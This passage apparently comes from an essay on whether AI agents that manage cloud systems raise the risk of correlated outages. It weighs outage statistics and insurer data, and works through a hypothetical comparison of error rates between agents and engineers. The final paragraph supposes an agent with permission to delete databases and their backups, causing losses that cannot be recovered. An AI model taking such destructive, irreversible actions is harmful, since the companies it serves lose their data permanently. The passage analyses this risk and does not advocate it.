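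*Critical cloud outage risk remains significant despite decline in occurrence* (Jain, 2026) reports that the critical downtime Parametrix recorded fell from 244.8 hours in 2024 to 175.3 in 2025, although 2025 included the largest event the company had ever recorded. The fall is weak evidence against the idea that agents were already making clouds less reliable. But total downtime can fall in a year when the worst outage gets worse, so it doesn't settle how far a shared mistake could spread.

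Insurers face the same lack of data. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* says that records of cyber losses are sparse and that victims sometimes hide them, so past events alone can't show how large an extreme loss could be.

Another objection is that shared mistakes predate AI agents. Ordinary automation already repeats errors, as Ubuntu's updater did at Datadog. Human engineers share templates and guidelines, and in the Bank of England's scenario many firms made the same mistake without AI.

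The useful figure is therefore how much harm agents add compared with engineers doing the same work. If engineers copying a popular template would have made the encryption mistake at 80 of the five hundred companies, and agents make it at 200, agents add 120 cases. If agents read the plan more often than tired engineers do and make the mistake at only 30, they prevent 50. We can't tell from the outages which case is closer to the truth, because they don't include the same work done by both engineers and agents.

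The worst case could also be more severe than past outages suggest. In nearly all the outages described here, customers' data survived, and recovery meant reconnecting or restarting existing systems. Datadog was an exception, permanently losing a small amount of data. An agent with permission to delete databases and their backups could cause a loss that restarting systems would not repair, and these outages don't show how long a large group of companies would take to recover from that.
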